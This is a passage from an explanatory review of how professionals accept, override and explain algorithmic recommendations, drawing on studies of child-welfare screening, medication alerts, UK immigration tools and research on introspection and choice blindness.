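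De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with what staff did. Staff chose to investigate 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake. The difference was larger when the tool had understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Later outcomes supported these choices, as the agency opened a case after the investigators' visit for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

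A log from those months would contain the wrong score and the decision, so a sound response to a faulty output would look like ordinary disagreement. Staff may not have known the tool was faulty. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were still correct. Many may have relied on these sources and given the score little weight. They were less successful when the score overstated risk, where their decisions differed clearly only at the top of the scale.

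For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline, observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors to learn how they worked with the tool. Staff often discounted a high score because they could explain it. In one case, the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents had repeatedly reported each other during a dispute, and each report could raise the score. Staff also investigated a low-scoring case because a relative missing from the tool's data was visiting the child.

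The county told staff little about how the tool worked, partly to stop them from manipulating it, so some ran it with and without a particular family member and compared the scores. One worker was reluctant to enter too many types of allegation if this would push up the score unfairly. If the system keeps only the final run, an auditor can't tell whether a worker tried other inputs or left something out.

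Officially, one call screener and one supervisor handle each case, but staff share an open office and used to bet on what score a family would get. When the tool gave a score of 19 that nobody could explain, they discussed it. Several said they sometimes accepted a high score against their own judgement because managers reviewed the number of overrides at monthly meetings.

Many small adjustments of this kind can change who faces an investigation. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) used updated county data and found that the tool alone would have made more racially disparate decisions than staff made with it. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant to a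 family's present situation. Such judgements are one plausible source of the difference, but the summary does not establish whether staff reduced the disparity on purpose.

Even a rating that workers enter themselves can be a poor guide to what they think. Saxena and Sage (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared scores from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form that more than 30 US states have adopted, with the notes of caseworkers who used it. They found significant discrepancies between the scores and the family risk described in the notes. Developers have since built algorithms on such assessments, so any judgement that caseworkers didn't record on the form would be missing from those algorithms too.

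### Results that come without reasons

Professionals often have to decide what to do with an AI result that nobody can explain to them. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital who used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first judgement and gave no reasons. In one department, radiologists regularly probed the AI's result against their own reading and took it into account. Radiologists in the other two departments did not, and the results had little influence on their final judgements. If a diagnosis matched the AI's, the log would look the same in all three departments.

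*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) followed the introduction of a crime-prediction algorithm in the Dutch police for 31 months. Intelligence officers had to translate the algorithm's predictions for police managers. At first they passed the predictions on, later they interpreted them, and eventually they substituted their own judgement, because neither they nor the managers could see how the algorithm had reached its results. A log that held only the prediction and the managers' decision would omit what the officers told the managers.

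Professionals can also ignore an output that is on their screen. Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, interviewed 12 Stockholm doctors whose software displays an automatic interpretation beside each recording of a patient's heartbeat. This was conventional software, older than the AI systems that the doctors were asked to imagine. One doctor did not use the interpretation. Another said "I don't look at it" but then described getting irritated by the interpretations, so even asking a doctor may not establish whether they read an output.

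### Six unrecorded acts and their log entries

Six acts recur across these studies. The table applies each one to the benefits office, where the log can record only Accept or Reject.

| Unrecorded act | What the caseworker does | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Partial adoption | The system recommends stopping a payment and reclaiming last month's. She stops the payment but reclaims nothing. | Accept or Reject, depending on which button seems closer |
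| Second opinion | She works out the claimant's income herself, then looks at the output to check her answer. | Accept if the two match, as if she had simply followed the system |
| Changed question | "Income above limit" makes her ask whether the claimant still has that job. He has lost it, so she grants the claim. | Reject, as if the output had been useless |
| Adjusted inputs | She removes an outdated payslip and runs the system again. | Accept, with the first run missing unless the system stores every run |
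| Consultation | A colleague who knows the employer explains an odd entry on the payslip. | One user name |
| Silent disregard | She decides from the documents and never reads the output. | Accept or Reject, depending on whether her decision happens to match |

Better software could record some of this. If the office stored every run with its inputs, an auditor could see that the caseworker had removed a payslip. If stopping and reclaiming had separate buttons, the auditor could also see that she had followed half of the recommendation. The remaining acts happen in her head or in conversation, so logging more system events would not capture them.

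### How far small studies generalise

A small study can establish that a behaviour occurs, but it gives little indication of how often. In the 2023 sepsis study, seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Even if the 24 had been a random sample of intensive-care clinicians, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%. But they were volunteers from a single hospital system, and the researchers had chosen cases in which the AI was likely to provoke disagreement. The clinicians also had no patient in front of them. Eleven said they would next gather more information at the bedside, for instance with an ultrasound scan, which might have settled many of the disagreements in a real ward.

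Watching people at work avoids this artificiality but yields few decisions. At the Allegheny hotline, Kawakami and colleagues watched call screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. Two supervisors made another 14 decisions with it. Much of what the study reports about reruns, bets and pressure from managers therefore comes from what staff said in conversation. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) covers some of the same ground and draws on a longer study, in which a researcher spent eight months sitting in on team meetings and interviewing staff at a child-welfare agency in the midwestern United States that serves about 900 families. That agency used simpler tools, yet Kawakami and colleagues cite the study as evidence that manipulation of inputs is a real concern there too.

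The observers in Allegheny saw staff draw on details that the tool lacked. The analysis of wrong scores, which covered thousands of reports, found the pattern one would expect if staff did so routinely. The two methods have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion about that office.

Figures from one office may not apply to another, even if they are consistent within the first. In Allegheny, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have been labelled mandatory before the tool existed, and 71% of such cases afterwards. In Colorado, a related tool barely changed the relationship between scores and investigations. Allegheny made it harder to go against a high score, whereas Colorado let teams choose whether to consult the tool, and this difference could explain much of the contrast. Another office should expect to find the same kinds of act among its staff, but it would have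 to measure how common they are.

The findings may also become outdated as people and systems change. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that hotline staff coped with wrong scores partly because they had learned the job without the tool. When Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine call screeners had never done the job without it. AI systems in radiology have also improved, and according to Knowable Magazine they now match or exceed physicians' performance. A radiologist who disregards a result today may therefore be giving up more than one who did so when Lebovitz and her colleagues conducted their hospital study.

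The largest gap in this evidence is how professionals use language models. The systems in these field studies produced scores, flags, predictions or treatment plans, and the people using them could do little to shape the output beyond changing the data. A professional who uses a language model can rephrase a request until the answer suits her, or keep one sentence of a long reply. The Headway study of therapists' notes involved a language model, but it compared auditors' pass rates and did not observe how the auditors read the model's recommendations. A chat log would at least preserve each request, whereas the Allegheny staff left no such record when they reran the tool. The log would still not show which answer the professional believed, or whether she had made up her mind before she asked.

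## How reliable are the reasons people enter when they override a system?

The simplest way to record reasons in a log is to add a field where users enter them. Hospitals have tried this for more than twenty years with medication alerts, the warnings that prescribing software shows when, for example, a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. Doctors who override an alert often have to give a reason, and researchers have compared many of these reasons with patients' records.

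The largest body of evidence on recorded reasons comes from alerts shown to doctors when they prescribe drugs, but many of the studies are old, and most of the alerts follow fixed rules instead of a model trained on data. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies published between 2000 and 2017. Override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. An alert also arrives after the doctor has chosen a drug, so overriding it means keeping to her own plan, whereas a benefits caseworker sees the recommendation before she has decided anything.

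### How a reason field works

Suppose the benefits office adds a reason field to its screen. Its designers have to choose a trigger, the action that makes the field appear. In the HL7 specification and most of the systems described below, the trigger is an override. The designers also decide whether the field is a hard stop, which the caseworker must respond to before continuing, or a soft stop, which she can skip.

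Reason codes are quick to pick and easy to count, but a caseworker can only choose from the reasons the designers thought to list. Lists often end with "other" and a free-text box, which can hold any reason but takes time to fill in and read.

The last choice is the default, the value the software stores when the caseworker enters nothing. If the default is a plausible reason such as "documents checked", an auditor can't tell whether the caseworker checked the documents or only pressed Enter. If the default is blank, the auditor has less to read but isn't misled.

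### Four million overrides in two hospitals

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues analysed every medication alert in two Saudi hospitals from June 2015 to December 2017 (*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, 2022). Prescribers overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730 alerts (95%). After each override, the software displayed a menu of ten reasons and an eleventh entry, "No Overridden Reason Selected", followed by a prompt for free text.

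Prescribers left 37.7% of overrides with that entry. For another 43.3%, the recorded reason was "Physician Approved Override", which adds almost no information beyond the override itself. Fewer than 0.5% of overrides had any free text, and 68% of those texts were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", so roughly one override in a thousand had a meaningful comment.

The menu was partly to blame because its options, apart from "Other", named who had reviewed, addressed or approved the alert and gave no clinical reason. For instance, a doctor who wants a patient to take nine milligrams of the blood thinner warfarin may have to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could treat each as a duplicate of the others. She would know why the alert was wrong but find no option for that reason. Alerts about duplicates made up 80% of the total, and on the wards the software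 produced about three alerts for every drug ordered, so few doctors would have had time to type an explanation each time.

An override with a poor reason was not necessarily a poor decision. Two researchers examined 307 of the overrides alongside the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. They had sampled similar numbers of most alert types, so the figure would be slightly higher if each type were weighted by how often it occurred. They judged overrides of allergy alerts appropriate least often, including only 16 of 37 for newly recorded drug allergies. The reason "Physician Approved Override" applies equally to a harmless duplicate and a dangerous allergy, so an auditor could not use it to find the overrides that needed attention.

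### Reasons that promise an action

A more specific list can produce reasons that are easier to check. At 36 primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals, prescribers had to pick one of five codes to override a serious drug-interaction alert. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 496 of these overrides from 2009 to 2011. They judged 158 (32%) inappropriate because the drug combination exposed the patient to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, or made a drug less effective.

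Prescribers' most common reason, given for 218 overrides, was "will monitor as recommended". The published counts imply that the researchers judged 97 of these inappropriate. For the overrides they considered appropriate, the researchers searched the patients' records for evidence that supported the reason entered.

| Code | What the researchers looked for | Cases where they found it |
|---|---|---|
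| Will monitor as recommended | An order for the relevant test within a set time, such as three weeks for a blood-clotting test | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | The recommended change of dose or, if the alert specified none, suitable monitoring and any change it called for | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug for its level in the body to settle | 63 of 78 (81%) |

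A prescriber who chose "will monitor" may have meant it and then forgotten, or may have picked the first option that closed the alert. The code is the same in both cases, but the clinic can follow it up, because software could check three weeks later whether anyone had ordered the test. Software couldn't do the same for "Physician Approved Override", because that code doesn't name a planned action.

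In these records, a blank field was weak evidence that the prescriber had no reason. Prescribers chose "other" 98 times and left the text box empty in 80 of those cases, although the software asked for details. The patient's notes contained a possible reason in 70 of the 80. In 47 of them, the patient had previously received both drugs together, so the code for a previously tolerated combination would probably have fitted.

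The 32% figure depends partly on the codes prescribers chose. Slight and colleagues reviewed patients' records only for overrides they classed as appropriate, and they sent those marked "already tolerated", "no reasonable alternatives" or "other" straight to that review. An override marked "other" with nothing typed was therefore not classed as inappropriate, whereas 97 marked "will monitor" were. Poly and colleagues report that reviewers in the wider literature also considered the stated reason when judging whether an override was appropriate, along with guidelines and patients' charts, so such verdicts are not a fully independent test of the reasons. The sample behind the 32% figure is also untypical because it came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates.

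### Reasons entered before the visit has begun

A more recent alert had similar problems despite careful design. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert about patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 US clinics. The alert recommended a drug as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart. The doctor could not continue without accepting it, deferring it or giving a reason for overriding it.

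The alert appeared 1,243 times and doctors overrode it 742 times. In 650 of these overrides, they said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement (283), review the chart (188) or discuss the matter with the patient (179). Samal and colleagues take these answers as a sign that doctors had understood the recommendation and had good clinical reasons to wait. That is plausible, because many had not yet seen the patient that day. One wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". But a doctor who just wanted to clear the screen and start the visit could also have given the answer "will review chart".

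The trial's main results give the first interpretation some support. Doctors who received the alert placed orders in line with its advice more often than a comparison group that never saw it (49.9% against 34.6%), even though they signed few of the orders offered inside the alert. Some of them probably overrode the alert, which the log recorded, and then followed its advice later in the visit.

Doctors could also avoid giving a reason by choosing "remind me next visit". They did this 182 times, and in 18 of those cases they deferred the alert again at a later visit. Samal and colleagues suggest this may have been a workaround, although a doctor with more urgent problems to treat could have used the option honestly.

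### Where reason codes match the chart

Reason codes can be accurate when they record something the professional already has to establish. At an academic medical centre in Chicago, doctors had to state which infection they were treating whenever they prescribed an antibiotic to an outpatient. *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field* (Papanikolla, Bursua and colleagues, 2023) compared 350 randomly chosen prescriptions with the notes from the same visits. The field matched the notes in 324 cases (93%).

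In ten of the other 26, the doctor chose "other" and typed a correct answer that was already on the list. The remaining 16 were wrong, eight of them because doctors treating urinary tract infections had picked "genital tract infection". The centre replaced that confusing option with "sexually transmitted infection". Papanikolla and colleagues summarise earlier checks of hospital inpatients, which found match rates of 74% to 97%. In one of these checks, doctors chose "other" for 41% of orders, mostly because the list lacked the true reason.

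This field differs from an override menu in ways that probably help. Its options name particular infections, and the doctor needs a diagnosis to choose the drug. It also appears with every antibiotic order, so doctors can answer it without having to defend a departure from the system's advice. The benefits office could imitate it by asking which document decided the claim. However, the results show only that two records agree. The same doctor probably wrote both, so a mistaken diagnosis would have passed the check.

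### How comments expose faulty alerts

Even a few free-text comments can help the people who maintain a system. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that advised doctors to give emergency patients insulin. Doctors kept overriding it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin", and researchers found that the alert's logic was missing some earlier doses. In another project that the paper cites, researchers trained a simple text classifier to pick out important comments and used those comments to find malfunctions in 26% of the alert rules.

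Reading every override comment is difficult when staff at one hospital, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, wrote 85,886 in a year. Liu and colleagues asked two physicians and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts, excluding empty and single-character entries. Five experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. They found GPT-4's summaries more complete than the physicians' (3.4 against 2.7) and about as clear, accurate and useful. They found no invented content.

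Such a summary can help an engineer fix an alert, and a few informative comments among hundreds may be enough for that. But it can't establish why a particular doctor overrode the alert for a particular patient, especially if that doctor typed "x" as the reason.

When comments are missing or unhelpful, staff may have to ask people directly. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for faulty alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, using override counts. Eleven of about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of them, about isolating infectious patients, began to receive far more overrides in April 2023, and the dashboards did not show why. Technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews with clinical staff and managers pointed to several causes,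 including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 around that time.

### Asking for reasons only when people reject

A reason field that opens only on an override leaves every acceptance unexplained. In the benefits office, it would produce 60 reasons a month and none for the 940 acceptances. The four caseworkers who accepted the refusal of claim 4471 would still leave identical entries. Even in the office with careful caseworkers, 15 of the 30 wrong decisions were acceptances of the system's errors, so half the mistakes would have no recorded reason.

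The UK Home Office built this imbalance into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which enforcement step staff consider next. One set of rules helps staff prepare people's removal from the country. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, filed a complaint, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), which describes training manuals that the Home Office released after freedom of information requests.

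A caseworker who rejects an IPIC recommendation must choose an answer to the question "why do you want to reject this case" and can also add comments. The Home Office blacked out all the answers in the manuals except "reason not listed". A caseworker who accepts the recommendation does not have to give a reason. Under several sets of rules, caseworkers also have 20 days to change a rejection but only five to change an acceptance.

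According to the manuals, the reasons help identify problems in the rules and the data. Reasons for rejections suit that purpose, but they are of little use to a person facing removal, whose case went forward because someone accepted a recommendation. Privacy International argues that acceptances need closer scrutiny because they are more likely to harm the person concerned, and that the extra work of rejecting recommendations encourages staff to approve them without much thought. Whether a reason prompt has this effect is a separate question.

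The Home Office's evaluation of an IPIC pilot, which the complaint cites, found that staff accepted more cases than under the previous process. Better recommendations could explain the increase as easily as an incentive to accept. The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often when rejecting, and it recommended changing the list of reasons. IPIC's record of rejections was therefore weak too, at least during the pilot.

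The Home Office had defended the tool in an earlier dispute over how much of the manuals it should release. According to the *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator, the Home Office said that it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and has a person review every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not start any action, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework systems. The ICO accepted this account, but it was deciding only whether the Home Office could withhold information.

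The gap in IPIC matters less if caseworkers explain the action fully in those other systems. Privacy International doubts that the review is thorough enough for this, noting that the manuals tell staff to consult other records but not which information to examine or how to weigh it.

Privacy International filed its data protection complaint on 18 August 2025, and Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator, the ICO, was investigating. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the group wants an order that the processing stop or at least comply with the law. The ICO does not appear to have announced a decision as of early December 2026. In November, it reprimanded the Home Office over inaccurate records in a different system, Helios (*Home Office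 reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, 2026). Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, still lists IPIC among the tools that the immigration system is trying out or using.

### Reasons that the software writes

Software can also supply the reason. The complaint to the regulator covers a second rule-based tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep a GPS ankle tag or move to a handheld tracker. Privacy International reports that the tool also generated the review form. The form's standard text indicated that the tool had already assessed proportionality, meaning whether the tracking was justified given its burden on the person. There was no standard form for ending the tracking.

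The Home Office says it used the tool in every case over twelve weeks in 2023. In that time, staff completed 1,768 reviews and ended the tracking in 16. These figures don't show how many people should have been taken off tracking. But the standard text would appear on the form whether or not a caseworker had thought about proportionality, so it isn't evidence that they had. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 Home Office letter that mentions an automated recommendation.

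Prefilled orders carry a related risk. The kidney-disease alert came with a drug and a blood test already ticked, and in four cases a doctor appears to have signed the drug order by mistake. The errors came to light when patients contacted their doctors, including one who had noticed a drug on her list that she had never taken. Doctors could probably miss a preselected reason in the same way, and few patients would be able to notice it.

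A language model could go further and draft a separate reason for each case. For claim 4471, it might write "Payslips show income above the limit", and caseworker 17 could approve the sentence with the same click that accepts the recommendation. This would get rid of blanks and strings of random letters, but an auditor can at least tell from those that nobody gave a reason. Because the model would draw on the claimant's file, its draft would probably agree with the file. The draft could then pass the kind of check that Papanikolla and colleagues applied to antibiotic prescriptions, even if the caseworker had never opened the payslips. The summaries that Liu and colleagues tested avoid this problem because clinicians wrote the comments before the model processed them.

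The office could reduce the risk by storing the model's draft separately from the caseworker's final text and labelling the author of each, so that any changes she made would be visible. If she left the draft unchanged, the auditor would face the same uncertainty as with an accepted recommendation.

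## How well can people say why they decided?

Caseworker 17 might replace the model's draft with her own reason for refusing claim 4471, such as "Payslips show income above the limit". She could sincerely believe this and still be wrong about why she refused the claim. She may have leaned towards refusal as soon as she saw the system's recommendation, and only then found the payslips convincing. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how well people can detect such influences on their own decisions.

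### The case against introspection

Much of the argument goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which proposed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this view, a person explaining a choice works out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, often drawing on explanations common in her culture, rather than remembering how she made it. Her explanation is therefore right only when the real cause is also an obvious one.

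In one of their experiments, presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Each shopper said which pair was of the best quality and explained the choice. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers had found the effect by accident, during a failed attempt to influence choices through the smell of the clothes.

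The same article describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that is closer to office work. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed the effects from a brief description of each fact. The researchers worked out the real effects by comparing the ratings of people who had read different versions.

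For intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. For the other three ratings, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14. The observers did about as well as the participants on all four ratings, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on shared ideas about what makes a person seem intelligent or likeable. They therefore proposed a strict standard: a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. "Income above the limit" would not meet this standard as a reason for a refusal, since anyone who knew the rules could guess it.

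People may find it especially hard to notice the influence of an AI recommendation if it works as an anchor, a value that pulls later estimates towards it. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook many such effects. They report a study in which 60 students estimated the average behaviour of participants in three experiments, some after learning how one participant had behaved. This information strongly affected some estimates and had no effect on others, but these students reported relying on it to the same moderate extent each time.

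Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people may have denied being influenced to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Their results therefore show that sincere reports can be badly wrong, but not how often they are in ordinary work.

### Defending a choice one did not make

The stockings study compared groups, so it could not establish that any particular person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individual reasons in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then laid the pictures face down and slid one across the table. In some rounds, the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

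In three of the rounds with an explanation, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face that the participant had rejected. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including cases where they said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

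Three raters judged the explanations for confidence, detail and emotion without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices the participant had not made. Some participants cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original face, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so some explanations still reflected the real choice.

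The researchers call this effect choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found it in choices of jam and tea, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps. People missed at least half of the swaps even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, notes that many participants miss a swap even when researchers take attention and engagement into account.

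Choosing between faces or jams is a matter of taste, and a caseworker who knows the rules would probably be quicker to notice that her approval had been changed to a refusal. The experiments are more troubling for auditors, who might trust a confident, detailed explanation more than a vague one. In the face experiment, neither confidence nor detail distinguished real reasons from invented ones.

### Which thoughts people can report

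*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out a theory of when people can report their thoughts successfully. Whatever a person attends to enters her short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. She can put a thought into words while it is there. Some of these thoughts pass into long-term memory, and she may retrieve them later, though perhaps incompletely or mixed up with similar cases. If she never attended to something, she has no memory of it and has to infer an answer when asked about it.

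Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head might first work out that 7 times 45 is 315, then add 450 to get 765. She can report these steps because she had to hold each result in mind. She has no steps to report for 3 plus 4, because she recalled the answer directly from memory.

The theory implies that people report best while they are working or immediately afterwards. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1963 experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people stated the rule they were following as they sorted cards. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Reports become less reliable after a long series of similar cases, when memories interfere with one another. Nisbett and Wilson likewise doubted delayed reports, and expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time. Both accounts give reason to doubt what caseworker 17 writes in September about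 a claim she handled in March.

The wording of a question also matters. If a manager asks "Did you check the pay period?", the caseworker can say yes without remembering anything about the claim. Mentioning the pay period unprompted, along with what she found, is better evidence. When no option on a fixed list matches how she thought about the case, she may have to infer which is closest, and Ericsson and Simon point out that her answer won't show that she did. A reason code could therefore be inaccurate even when the caseworker chose it carefully.

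Ericsson and Simon thought that participants could not have answered many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's studies from memory. In the job-application experiment, for example, each participant read only one version of the file. The effect of the spilled coffee was a difference between groups who read different versions, so no participant could have observed it in her own thinking.

### Why experts may not know how they know

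Practice makes some thoughts harder to report. As people repeat a task, they stop holding the result of each intermediate step in short-term memory, which makes them faster but leaves them less to describe. Ericsson and Simon cite a study by Dean and Martin in which people learned pairs of items and could use an item from an earlier list to link them. Most reported using such a link, but those who practised the pairs for ten extra rounds reported it significantly less often, presumably because they no longer needed it.

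People also have few steps to report when they decide by recognising a familiar pattern. They can match the pattern in a tenth of a second or less, and they notice only the result. A caseworker with twenty years' experience may see at once that a payslip looks wrong but be unable to say why. If a form requires an explanation, she may give a rule from her training that she didn't use this time. An auditor who treated a weak explanation as a sign of careless work could judge the most experienced staff most harshly.

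Researchers have tested experts' self-knowledge by asking how much weight they give each fact, then estimating the actual weights from their decisions. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reviews several such studies. In one, the stated and estimated weights of 13 stockbrokers correlated at only 0.34. Newell and Shanks think the method partly explains the low correlation, because it compares a single rating, given at the end, with a pattern drawn from many decisions. The method can also mislead when two facts usually occur together. A doctor might treat high blood pressure and excess weight as interchangeable warning signs and rate both as very important, but rely on only one in any given case.

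People did better on an easier test. Family doctors decided whether to prescribe for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of estimated weights, one of them based on the doctor's own decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own approach. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, against 25% by chance, so the doctors had some limited knowledge of how they had decided.

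### When reports prove accurate

Newell and Shanks argue that psychologists have overstated unconscious influences on decisions because they often tested awareness badly. In their view, researchers should ask people about information relevant to the decision, ask at the time or soon after, give them good cues for remembering, and avoid pressing them for a particular answer.

Newell and Shanks think the stockings study fails the first of these requirements. Shoppers mostly examined the pairs from left to right. If they preferred each new pair so long as it was no worse than the last, they would end up with the right-most pair and be correct to say they had chosen on quality. Position would have affected only the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare this with a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Few people would say the day of the week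 had unconsciously influenced her.

A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article adds that shoppers had no good reason to report because the stockings were identical, so the study shows little about people who do have reasons. This objection is weaker against the face experiment, where the pictures differed. Other commentators rejected Newell and Shanks's standards of evidence, and Shanks and Newell replied that researchers should not have to start by assuming that all decisions are unconscious.

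*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that people can accurately report how they decided. In three of its studies, 723 participants each made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as size or traffic noise. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices.

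The stated and estimated weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Many participants had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered these correlations only slightly. The 147 decision scientists who predicted the result for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

Morris and colleagues also compared participants with observers, as Nisbett and Wilson's standard requires. They showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them for accuracy, but the observers' estimates correlated with the actual weights at only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Participants apparently knew something about their choices that an observer could not work out. Participants were worse at describing their method, such as whether they had weighed several features or relied on one. Only 35 to 47% described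 it fully correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

These conditions favoured accurate reports, because participants saw every feature in a labelled table and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Accuracy also varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured explained the variation. Results might be similar for a claim with three clearly labelled figures, but probably not for one with forty pages of scanned letters.

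### What people say about an AI's influence

None of those participants were given an AI recommendation. Recent studies that compare the stated and measured influence of AI have found that people sometimes overstate it and sometimes understate it. In *First Impressions* (2026), people saw AI summaries and user reviews and ranked them by helpfulness. They ranked the AI summary higher in 15.6% of observations, but it had the larger effect on their decisions in about 27 to 28%. The researchers infer that people were influenced, without recognising it, by information they said they discounted. The rankings are only indirect evidence of this, since someone could find a summary unhelpful and still know that it had influenced them.

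Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found the opposite pattern. Participants decided on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot or another person, or without advice. They rated the chatbot as more convincing and trustworthy than the human adviser, yet donation decisions did not differ between the three conditions. Shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out, but a high rating for an adviser was still a poor guide to its overall effect. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) therefore separately measures what people think of an AI, whether they recognise its influence, and how much their decisions change.

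More specific questions may help. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants said after each case whether the AI had affected their thinking in any of eight ways. Those who had seen a recommended treatment were more likely than those who had seen other kinds of AI advice to say that it gave them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. A person could notice and remember these effects, but an outsider would also expect a recommendation to have them, so the pattern doesn't prove that participants were reporting from memory.

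### What to ask the person who decided

The benefits office can choose questions that a caseworker can answer from memory. The table applies Ericsson and Simon's theory to some questions the office might ask just after a decision.

| Question | What the caseworker can draw on |
|---|---|
| What did you look at, and what stood out? | Memory of what she attended to |
| Were you unsure about anything? | Memory of any doubt she was aware of |
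| What did you take the recommendation to mean? | Memory, if she stopped to interpret it |
| Which rule did you apply? | Memory if she worked through the rule, otherwise her training |
| How much did the recommendation influence you? | Inference about cause and effect |
| Would you have refused the claim without it? | Inference about a situation that never arose |
| How do you usually decide such claims? | A general theory, perhaps with a few remembered cases |

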